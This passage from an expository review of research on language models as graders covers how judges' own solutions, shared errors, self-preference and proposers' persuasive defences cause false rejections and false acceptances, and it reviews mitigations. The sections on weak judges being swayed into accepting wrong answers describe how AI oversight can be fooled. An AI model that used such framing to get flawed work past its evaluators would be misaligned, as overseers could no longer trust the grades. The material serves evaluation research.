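On hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake of this kind, and the share grew with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that faulty solutions are a large cause of false rejection.

The other 60.9% need a different explanation. GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some mistakes. GPT-4o may also have objected to the candidate's working, since its prompt asked it to identify any mistakes or inaccurate information. An answer counted as correct if its final result was right, and weak models sometimes reach the right result by bad reasoning. The platypus candidate, for example, included a barely intelligible step about which animals had been "ruled out". Rejecting such an answer counts as a false rejection even if the judge's objection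 to the working is reasonable.

The 39.1% may also include mistakes that did not cause the rejection, because the second step counts any false statement in the judge's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o made mistakes when it accepted a correct answer. The 39.1% would be much stronger evidence that mistakes cause rejections if that rate were 5% than if it were 35%. Even that comparison would be partly circular, because a judge that accepts a correct answer has usually agreed with it, so its reasoning will tend to match the known answer.

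In the earlier problem about Alice's and Bob's coloured balls, GPT-4o wrote that the candidate was wrong to conclude 1/3 before it gave its own figure of 1/5, so the written 1/5 can't have caused the objection. GPT-4o may have already been working toward 1/5, or it may have produced the number to support a rejection it had already announced. GPT-4.1-mini's check would count either case as a solving mistake.

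Two other results from the same experiments are hard to explain if judges only match final answers. The first is that, on problems every model solved at least once, judges accepted correct answers from strong models slightly more often than correct answers from weak ones. The final answers were equally right, so the judges must have been responding to something else in the text, perhaps the quality of the working.

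The other concerns solving ability. On mathematics problems where 20% to 30% of all attempts succeeded, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. If their errors never coincided with the candidates', the agreement formula would give balanced accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70. Both judges scored about 0.70, so Qwen3-32B's greater solving ability did not make it a better judge on these problems. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show whether it fell short of 0.80 by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones.

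Solving mistakes therefore probably cause many false rejections on hard problems. The 39.1% figure counts gradings that contain a mistake, so the share of false rejections caused by a mistake could be lower or higher.

### Changing the solution and nothing else

An experimenter can test causation more directly by giving the judge a right solution, then a wrong one, and comparing the marks. Yeadon and colleagues did this with 1,151 questions, most worth one or two marks, from British school examinations and university physics textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three human markers graded each one, with their majority verdict as the standard.

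Five models then marked the same answers with no solution, with the official solution, and with a corrupted one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the corrupted versions by altering the official answer in one of five ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or changing it by a factor of ten. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the marks available, so 0.1 means a model was off by a tenth of the marks on average.

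| Marker | No solution | Official solution | Corrupted solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
| Committee (mean of the five marks) | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

Individual human markers differed from their majority verdict by 0.051 on average. Every model did better with the official solution than with none, and much worse with a corrupted one.

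The human markers gave full marks to 652 of the answers. A model can only err on these by marking too low, so the error measures how much credit correct answers lose. The corrupted solutions raised it to between 0.29 and 0.60, depending on the model. The official solutions didn't lower the committee's error, which was 0.079 with no solution and 0.084 with the official one. All of the overall improvement must have come from better marking of the other 499 answers, which were faulty. The figures imply that the error on those fell from about 0.19 to about 0.08.

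The corrupted solutions did less damage to the ranking of the answers. The committee's rank correlation with the human marks (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.849 with no solution, 0.885 with the official solution and 0.772 with a corrupted one. One reason is that the models didn't follow the corrupted solutions consistently. The average answer earned 61.6% of the available marks, so a marker that gave every answer zero would have had an error of 0.616, about twice the committee's 0.316. Averaging across the models also helped, since their individual correlations with a corrupted solution ranged from 0.589 to 0.744.

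There was only one answer per question, though, so this ranking compares answers to different questions. It doesn't show that a marker with a wrong solution could choose the better of two answers to the same question. The earlier experiments with GPT-4o suggest that a judge's own wrong solution hurts it most when making that kind of choice.

#### From supplied solutions to self-written ones

The physics experiment shows that a wrong solution can make capable judges reject correct answers. It doesn't show how often a judge's own wrong solution does so, because the experimenters supplied the solutions.

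The prompt also encouraged the models to defer to a solution when there was one, by telling them to compare the answer with it and be strict about credit. It allowed credit for another method if clearly correct, but many correct answers were evidently still rejected. Strict wording can cause false rejections even without a wrong solution. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested small judges with a system prompt that described a strict grader. When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, the strict prompt cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, which they attribute to rejected correct answers. The same prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

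Yeadon and colleagues used the strict wording with both official and corrupted solutions, so it can't by itself explain why results were so much worse with the corrupted ones, though it may have widened the difference. It also complicates the comparison with the first condition, where the models had neither a solution nor the strict wording.

The models had little opportunity to detect the corruption because they were prompted to give only a mark. In a small pilot, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more accurately when it reasoned step by step first, whether or not it was given a solution. A judge that solves the problem first at least writes out some reasoning before its verdict.

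However, a solution the judge writes itself could do more harm than one it is given, because the judge is less likely to recognise its own mistakes.

If self-written solutions had the same effect as supplied ones, they would still be worth using when enough of them were right. Suppose a share w of the judge's solutions is wrong. The committee's expected error would be

0.083 × (1 − w) + 0.316 × w

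This stays below 0.127, the error with no solution, as long as w is less than about 19%. The real threshold could easily be different. Questions that a judge solves wrongly are probably also hard to mark without a solution, which would raise the threshold. But a judge may find its own mistakes harder to overrule than a flipped sign, which would lower it.

### When the judge never writes its answer down

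A judge might also compare the candidate with an answer that never appears in its response. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* includes an unexpected result that its researchers explain in this way. They took 500 factual questions from HaluEval, a collection that pairs correct answers with invented ones, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag answers that contained an error. They had predicted that hiding the question would make the judge worse. It did better:

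| What Gemini saw | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 20% | about 78% |
| The question and the answer | 54% | 83% |
| The question, the answer and the background facts | 15% | 85% |

With the question in its prompt, Gemini rejected far more correct answers and caught only slightly more wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the question elicited Gemini's own answer, which then served as a hidden reference. They add that the two prompts were also worded differently, so they can't isolate the cause.

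Gemini accepted 46% of the correct answers when it could see the question. If it accepted an answer only when it matched the one it would have given, as the agreement model assumes, it should be able to answer about 46% of these questions correctly. In another of the paper's experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% of 500 HaluEval questions correctly without background facts, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.6%. Gemini's own score could be different, so this is only a rough check, but 46% is plausible.

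A test on different material, RAGTruth, gives the idea less support. RAGTruth contains longer answers that models wrote from retrieved passages, in which people marked the errors. Showing Gemini the question along with the answer, but not the passages, raised its false alarms only from 14.0 to 15.0 per error-free answer. This is weak evidence against a hidden reference, because a judge that checks many separate statements has less use for a guess at the overall answer.

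The researchers also had Gemini write out the relevant background from memory, without a source, before judging the HaluEval answers. Gemini became more lenient in general, flagging 43% of correct answers, down from 54%, and 65% of wrong ones, down from 83%. If a hidden belief had been causing the rejections, stating it openly might have been expected to cause more of them. The researchers think Gemini was confirming its own reconstruction of the facts. If the candidate answer influenced that reconstruction, as happened when GPT-4 copied a candidate's miscount, the two would naturally agree.

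A simpler possibility is that the question leads the judge to flag an error whenever it can't confirm the answer. Such a judge would also accept correct answers only where it knew the facts, but it would reject the rest without having a different answer of its own. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having Gemini answer all 500 questions and checking whether its false rejections fall on questions where it gives a different answer or on questions it can't answer. For now, prior belief is a reasonable but unproven explanation of the 54%.

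### How firmly a judge keeps its answer

A judge's wrong solution does harm mainly when the judge sticks to it after seeing a correct answer, as happened in the cases from Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o kept its score of 1/5 and Qwen2.5-72B kept its verdict of "no", although both had accepted nearly everything they needed to reach the right answer.

Judges can also abandon correct verdicts too easily when other judges disagree. In a debate experiment in *SLMJury*, three judges graded an answer separately. If they disagreed, each read and criticised the others' verdicts and reasoning, and could revise its own verdict, for up to five rounds. One test used three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness. Their verdicts after debate were right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies initially disagreed, a copy that had been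 right switched to a wrong verdict after reading incorrect arguments.

Groups of different models did no better. The best trio that debated under the same token limit reached 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member alone. Laddha and colleagues describe stronger models dropping correct verdicts in response to weaker models' arguments.

These judges were defending verdicts rather than their own solutions, and they had a reference answer throughout. They also faced two opponents who could reply, whereas a judge grading a candidate answer has no opponent. The experiment therefore probably overstates how readily a judge would abandon its own solution. It does illustrate the earlier point that a judge gains only if it abandons wrong solutions more often than right ones. In these debates, the judges changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

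### The right solution in another form

Judges given a trusted reference also reject correct answers, and their own solving ability can explain few of those rejections. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges of up to 14 billion parameters, each on 64,824 gradings with a reference. The best three, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, were right about 89% of the time when they gave a one-word verdict. False rejections made up 35% to 40% of their errors, or roughly 4% of all gradings.

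Many of these false rejections were on MATH, the set of competition problems, where the judges sometimes rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. Others were on general reasoning questions where the judges misread the context. Laddha and colleagues don't count the notation cases separately, so the share of the 4% due to notation is unknown.

Even software can struggle to recognise that two mathematical answers are equal. For example, x² + 2x + 1 equals (x + 1)², but the two share few symbols. The program that produced the correct labels in *SLMJury* tries up to five methods on such answers. It standardises the notation, works out fractions, subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero, evaluates both at random points, and finally looks for plain numbers. When a program marked a mathematics answer wrong, Zhou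 and colleagues rechecked the answer with other programs and two language models.

A judge that answers in one word has to recognise such equivalences without writing any working. Yet these three judges were between 0.2 and 0.8 points less accurate on MATH with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning than with a one-word verdict. Accuracy here counts both kinds of error, so reasoning could have prevented some false rejections while introducing some false acceptances.

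In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues looked for answers that the human markers had given full marks and all five models had given zero. They found nine when the models had no solution and twelve when the models had the official one. The increase is too small to mean much on its own, but it agrees with the result for the 652 full-mark answers, where the official solution also didn't help.

In some of the nine cases, as with the soccer field, the answers differed only by rounding. The models had no official solution in these cases, so they can't have been comparing 9.361 with the textbook's 9.4. If they compared it with anything, it was with an answer of their own, perhaps a rough one, since the prompt left no room for working. Other cases were physically sound explanations that the models marked wrong, apparently because of their wording.

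The remaining cases were estimates. One question asks how many books fit in a library with 3,500 square metres of floor, shelves stacked eight high, corridors 1.5 metres wide and books 4 centimetres thick. If the shelves are 25 centimetres deep and line one side of each corridor, each metre of shelving takes up 1.75 square metres. That leaves room for 2,000 metres of shelving, which holds 400,000 books at 25 books per metre on each of eight levels. If the same shelves stand back to back, two metres of shelving take up 2 square metres, and the total is 700,000. The textbook's answer is 600,000. All three are sensible estimates, and a judge that had worked out any one of them would need to know how far an answer may differ from it.

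An official solution usually gives an answer without saying how far a response can differ from it and still be correct. A solution that the judge writes has the same gap unless the judge also works out which other answers would be acceptable.

### Tasks with many good answers

Some tasks have so many acceptable answers that a mismatch with the judge's own answer is only weak evidence of an error. Suppose a task has 20 good answers, all equally common, and the judge always gives one of them. A good candidate answer will match the judge's only 5% of the time, so a judge that requires a match will reject 95% of good answers.

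A correct proof can differ from the judge's own. A judge might prove that n is even whenever n² is even by showing that an odd n has an odd square, while a candidate argues from prime factors. The judge's proof establishes that the statement is true, but not that the candidate's steps are valid, so the judge has to check those steps one at a time. Its own proof may still help it find the difficult parts, such as a case the candidate skipped.

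When the answer is code, the judge's own program can help if the judge compares its output with the output of the program being graded. This works only if each input has one right output. If the task is to find any two numbers in a list that add up to ten, one program may return 3 and 7 and the other 4 and 6, and both are right.

The clearest experiment on tasks of this kind is the test on 310 news summaries from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in their 632 sentences with a human-written reference summary, the original article, both or neither:

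| Shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Wrong sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 93% |
| Reference summary | 85% | about 95% |
| Article | 31% | 84% |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 93% |

Including the article greatly reduced the false alarms. Adding the error-free reference summary brought most of them back and lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. Two repeat runs gave 0.619 and 0.627.

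A good summary can include a fact that the reference omits, and Gemini may have flagged such facts even when the article contained them. The researchers suspect that Gemini relied on the reference because two short texts are easier to compare than a summary and a long article. They tested only one judge on one set of summaries, but the effect is large, and a wrong solution can't explain it because the reference was right.

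Essays raise a further difficulty because there may be no way to know which marks are correct. Yeadon and colleagues had their five models mark 55 physics scripts, each containing five essays of about 300 words. The models gave an average of 52 out of 100, while the human markers gave 66. Giving the models the human markers' guidance document, which listed relevant course content and ideas to include, raised their average by only about one mark.

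Five sample scripts with their human marks raised the models' average mark to 64. The samples showed the models which marks are usual, and that removed most of the apparent harshness. But the models still didn't rank the scripts as the human markers did, with rank correlations close to zero in every condition. The human markers barely agreed with one another either, at 0.054 on average. Their marks are too inconsistent to show whether any particular essay deserved more than the models first gave it.

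Grading can still be reliable when a question has many good answers. The same study included 1,400 scientific plots from a laboratory course, where good plots can look different from one another. Three models marked them from 0 to 5 on a general scale that covered scientific correctness, clarity, and sensible axes, units and labels. The models had no reference plot to compare with, though they saw the notebook that led up to each one. Their total marks for each student's set of plots had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with the human marks. A criterion such as labelled axes fits every good plot, including those the judge wouldn't have drawn itself. RM-R1, an earlier judge, similarly writes grading criteria for chat, though it solves reasoning questions itself.

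## Wrong answers accepted because the judge made the same mistake

The triangle judge accepted candidate C because both had dropped the same minus sign and got an area of 0. The verdict would look the same if both had been right, so a match is good evidence of a correct answer only if wrong answers rarely match the judge's.

### What a match is worth

Suppose a judge can solve 140 of 200 questions. It grades one candidate answer to each, and 100 of these answers are correct, so an answer picked at random has a 50% chance of being correct. A match with the judge's own answer raises that chance, but how far depends on how the judge's mistakes relate to the candidate's:

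| Judge's mistakes | Correct answers matched | Wrong answers matched | Chance that a matching answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the candidate's, free text | 70 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 99% |
| Unrelated to the candidate's, four options | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 88% |
| On the same questions, wrong options evenly spread | 90 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 84% |
| On the same questions, same wrong answer 80% of the time | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 69% |

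If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the candidate's, the judge solves 70% of the questions the candidate got right and 70% of those the candidate got wrong, for a total of 140. If the judge tends to fail on the same questions as the candidate, it still solves 140, but 90 are questions the candidate got right and 50 are questions the candidate got wrong.

In general,

odds after a match = odds before × (share of correct answers matched / ρ)

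where ρ is the shared-error rate from the agreement model. Unrelated mistakes in free text multiply the odds by 70 here, and shared ones by only 2.25. Free text normally makes a match convincing because two mistakes seldom coincide, but that advantage disappears if the judge and the candidate are prone to the same mistake.

If a second judge also agreed, that would again multiply the odds that the answer is correct, provided its mistakes were independent of the others'. But if it makes the same mistakes as the first judge, its agreement adds almost no evidence.

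### Models judging their own answers about medical images

The shared-error rate should be highest when a model judges its own answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models that read images and text, including Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B. Each model answered questions about medical images from five datasets. In a fresh conversation, the same model then saw the image, the question and its earlier answer, and had to label the answer correct or incorrect. It had no reference answer and was not told to solve the question first.

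The models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. The results imply that they also accepted about 81% of the correct answers, so their verdicts did little to distinguish right from wrong. Much of the 71.0% could therefore be leniency, since a model that approves nearly everything will approve its own wrong answers even if it doesn't repeat the mistake when judging.

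Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. They collected 122,364 judgments and fitted a statistical model that controlled for how lenient each judge was and how easily judges in general accepted each model's errors. All six models still favoured their own wrong answers. Lingshu-7B's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 times higher when the answer was its own, and MedGemma's were 8.5 times higher, with the other four models in between.

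These figures are odds ratios, not ratios of probabilities. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 2.3 gives an acceptance rate of about 78%, and multiplying them by 8.5 gives about 93%.

### Solving again with the candidate hidden

A judge that can't see the candidate answer can't copy its mistake, but it can still make the same one. Jin and colleagues took questions that models had answered wrong and had the models answer them again from the image and question alone. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original error or compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, that share was 75.7%, while 16.0% of the new answers were wrong in a different way or unresolved, and 8.3% were right.

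In another of the paper's experiments, the same models initially answered 41% of questions from these datasets correctly. If a new attempt were independent of the first, it should succeed about that often on the questions the model had missed. The actual rate was 8.3%, which shows that the judge's attempt was hardly independent of the first, even though the candidate answer was hidden.

Some of the repetition is unavoidable, because a model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong twice must give the same wrong answer both times. But the models corrected only 13.9% of their errors on such questions, and 7.3% on open ones. A model that runs with little randomness will also tend to repeat its answers on any type of question. A judge that solves the problem in a separate call can likewise repeat the same mistakes when it grades its own model's answers.

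Jin and colleagues also had the judge grade each candidate answer against the new answer, which it had written without seeing the candidate. This more careful form of solve-then-judge grading did worse than the plain verdict, accepting 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76%. Averaged over the datasets, it accepted about 95% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones. By the formula above, a match would raise an answer's chance of being correct from 50% to 51%.

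The 90% is higher than the share of errors that the models repeated, so the comparison step probably also accepted some answers that differed from the judge's own.

The same method worked well in Zhou's experiment, where Qwen3-4B also graded its own answers. But those answers came from a format that suppressed reasoning, so their mistakes had a cause that the judge didn't share. In the medical experiment, the model had the same image and the same abilities when it answered and when it judged.

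### How far the medical results generalise

The 71.0% is probably too high for ordinary images. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on medical and general images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on the medical ones. They don't claim the medical content caused the gap. The models were also small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might make fewer mistakes or notice more of them.

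The risk also depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find it. A judge checking whether a finding is in the left lung has to look for it again, which is about as hard as answering the question. When checking is much easier than solving, as with factoring a number, a judge can catch its own earlier mistake.

Models also repeat their own errors on tasks without images. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Errors in two attempts by the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for attempts by two different models. The random part of each attempt was independent, but it was small compared with the error the model made every time. Changing the judge helped more than asking the same one again, but much of the error remained.

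### Mistakes that different models share

Kim and colleagues also studied 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Every pair of models was above the chance rate.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the overlap only a little. On the ten-option questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6. On the four-option questions, sharing a developer added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more there, and the agreement rate on shared failures was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option on nearly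 every question that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity differently, using CAPA, which applies the formula for Cohen's kappa to two models' answers.

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would choose the same option if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3%. If they choose the same option 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

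Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without a reference. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between resemblance and score averaged 0.84. Some of this reflects real quality, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

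This result fits the agreement model but doesn't show how many of the extra acceptances were mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers. A judge that can solve the same questions as the candidate will rightly accept more of the candidate's correct answers. Goel and colleagues also note that they observed similarity without changing it, so they can't establish that it caused the higher scores.

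Tieman and Markou counted only cases where two models gave the same wrong answer, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. They also corrected for wrong answers that models in general tend to give, by using the other 36 models to estimate how often a pair's mistakes on each question would coincide. On average, pairs still shared more mistakes than this predicted. The correction helps explain the overlap, but the mistakes it accounts for still matter in grading, because a judge is likely to accept a wrong answer that every model is prone to give, whichever model wrote it.

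### Whether the overlap grows as models improve

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues' results suggest the same trend, but both studies date from the first half of 2025.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as pairwise judges on 400 pairs from RewardBench. The table combines their accuracies and error correlations with two estimates that follow from them, assuming that judges in the same group err equally often:

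| Judges | Accuracy | Error correlation | Chance that one errs when another does | Pairs that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 47% | 16% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 50% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 60% | 5% |

The better judges had fewer mistakes in common, but those shared mistakes made up a larger share of their errors. If two judges from the strongest group agreed, the chance that their verdict was correct would rise from 92% to about 95%. It would rise to 99% if their errors were independent. A developer therefore gains less from adding a second strong judge than they would expect from the judges' accuracy alone.

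These correlations are an imperfect guide to ρ. The judges were choosing between two answers, so any two that erred on the same pair gave the same wrong verdict, whereas mistakes in free-text solutions can differ in more ways. The judges also didn't have to write a solution first.

Models also share some failures on open-ended mathematics. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The analysis didn't record whether the models gave the same wrong answers, but none of them could have supplied a correct solution for grading a candidate's answer to those 17 problems.

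*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of the items they labelled. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. About half of these confusions came from choosing the label "contradiction" too readily. A shared tendency like this can make judges agree on a wrong answer even when they don't believe the same false fact.

It is unclear why stronger models overlap more. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on preference data, the models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. That training was brief, so the much longer training that frontier models receive could still have an effect.

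### Preference for the judge's own style

A judge can also accept its own wrong answer because it is biased towards the answer's style. That bias should apply to correct answers too, so Jin and colleagues tested their six models on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the models favoured their own answers by 10.5 percentage points when the answers were correct and by 17.6 points when they were wrong, a difference of 7.1 points (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0).

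The models varied widely around this average. Gemma-4 favoured its own wrong answers by 26 points more than its own correct ones, and two other models did so by 10 and 14 points. The remaining three showed no clear difference.

Even the 10.5 points may not reflect style. A judge that re-solves a question it once answered correctly will often reach the same answer, but another model's correct answer may be to a question the judge can't solve. The judge would then accept more of its own correct answers because it could confirm more of them. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which leaves little style to recognise.

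With longer answers, it is harder to tell whether a judge accepted a wrong answer because of its style or because the judge made the same mistake. Tieman and Markou found that models with similar patterns in their open-ended writing also tended to share wrong answers on unrelated benchmarks. To test which explanation applies, an experimenter could have another model rewrite a wrong answer without changing its content. If the judge then rejected it, style would be the more likely explanation. A shared error would be more likely if the judge still accepted the answer and made the same mistake when solving the problem alone.

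### Accepting the candidate's framing

Some judges accept a wrong answer that they haven't reached themselves. Jin and colleagues asked Phi-4-Multimodal to judge two different answers to each of 255 questions, one answer at a time. It accepted both answers to 187 of the questions, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was yes and the other no. A judge that consistently compared answers with its own solution couldn't have accepted both.

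Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked at how judges reason when they make such errors. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or to a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A weaker model judged the solution. Claude Opus then read the judges' reasoning and labelled it with four categories:

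- Verification: the judge does its own work, such as deriving the rule or tracing the program.
- Shortcut: the judge repeats a claim as though it had checked it, or gives a verdict with almost no working.
- Frame inheritance: the judge accepts the proposer's description of the problem and checks the answer against that description.
- Rationalisation: the judge constructs a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

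Most errors on the puzzles came from frame inheritance, while most errors on programming came from shortcuts. No person checked the labels, so this overall difference is more trustworthy than any exact rate.

In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed a grid with 165 wrong cells and described the rule as an arrangement of four quadrants made from the input and flipped copies of it. Claude Opus 4.5, the judge, checked rows of the grid against this description, found that they matched, and accepted the answer. One of the puzzle's examples contradicts the description, but the judge never tested the description on that example.

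A judge that had independently found the same wrong rule would have given the same verdict. The way to tell the two apart is to keep the judge and the answers fixed and change what the proposer adds. Elasky and colleagues did this by showing judges either the answer alone or the answer with the proposer's defence of it. Their counts for the puzzles give these rates:

| Judge | Shown | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
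|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer alone | 36% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answer and defence | 49% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer alone | 40% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Answer and defence | 70% | 4% |

The defence made both judges accept more wrong answers, although their ability to solve the puzzles hadn't changed. Shared errors also probably don't explain most of these acceptances, because two independent mistakes would seldom produce the same grid. The defence helped the judges recognise correct answers, and their total errors fell. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would count the defence as an improvement.

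The programming errors show that a judge's check may test very little. One problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. For three nodes, it would try to build a tree with a total of 3, when the minimum is 5. Qwen3.5-35B accepted the program after tracing the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case, all of which the program passed. With so few tests, it could miss the error even without reaching a wrong solution of its own.

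Framing can also lead the judge to share the candidate's mistake if it solves the problem with the candidate's answer in view, as when GPT-4 copied a candidate's miscount into its own solution. Being good at a problem may not prevent this. Nam and colleagues had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. On spatial reasoning problems, GPT-4.1's success without the suggestion was only weakly correlated with its success with it (0.22). The correlation was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their performance without the suggestion was a better guide to which problems they would still solve with it.

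## Ways to make the verdict depend less on the judge's solution

### Checking the reference

A person can check the judge's solution before it becomes the reference. This deals with both kinds of error, because a correct reference doesn't contradict correct answers or repeat the candidate's mistake. Krumdick and colleagues found that a checked answer from GPT-4o works about as well as a human-written one, because the judge only compares the candidate's answer with the reference.

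Each question takes human time, but only once. A benchmark that tests 40 models on 500 questions needs 500 checks instead of 20,000 human verdicts. Checking saves much less time if every question is new and has only a few answers to grade.

Whoever checks a reference should also note which other forms of the answer to accept, such as different units or a rounded figure, because the markers that Yeadon and colleagues tested rejected some correct answers even when they had the official solution.

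Adding more references improves accuracy only slightly. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 judges averaged 81.4% accuracy with one reference from a frontier model, 82.2% with a vote over three references and 82.3% with a vote over five. The judges also agreed with one another more often when they had a reference, 81.4% of the time instead of 76.6%. Some of that agreement probably comes from sharing the reference, whether or not it is right.

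### Solving several times

If nobody can check the solution, the judge can solve the problem several times and use its most common answer. This corrects random slips but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. For example, it helps a judge that has a 70% chance of solving each question. It doesn't help a judge that also gets 70% of its solutions right but always solves the same questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others.

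| Solutions per question | Judge 1: majority right | Judge 2: majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% |
| 15 | 95% | 70% |

Real models fall in between. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when each vote is either right or wrong, the share of questions with a wrong majority approaches the share on which each vote is more likely to be wrong than right as the number of votes grows.

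If a model usually gives the same wrong answer and finds the right one in one attempt out of five, a majority vote over its attempts will almost always be wrong. Voting can therefore lower accuracy on most questions even as the average rises. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on 198 hard science questions. Voting raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

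In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The most common of 16 answers to a problem was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time, so choosing better among them couldn't have fixed most of the errors.

Eight further solutions from the same model rarely changed the result. Running eight programs that the model wrote for the problem helped more. When at least six programs agreed on a different answer, switching to it fixed 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. These experiments tested models on solving problems, not judging answers, but a judge that writes its own reference also has to solve the problem.

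*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared generating 16 solutions with generating one on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 80.9% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 90.1% to 93.4% for one with 7 billion, but both used about 16 times as many tokens. Taking the most common answer also worked better than having the model pick the best of its own solutions.

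Repeating the verdict, like repeating the solution, doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well models check mathematical working. Majority voting lowered one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered material from 76.3% to 32.0%, apparently because the model consistently misjudged that material.

### Abstaining when solutions disagree

Repeated solutions also show how consistent a judge is. If its five attempts at a problem give 3, 0, 6, 3 and 1, it can leave the grading to a person. Suppose Judge 1 gives a verdict only when at least four of its five solutions agree, and its wrong answers rarely coincide. It would then grade about 53% of questions, nearly always with a correct solution. Judge 2's five solutions always agree, so it would never abstain. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which consistency-based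 error detectors did worse than chance on mistakes that a model repeats.

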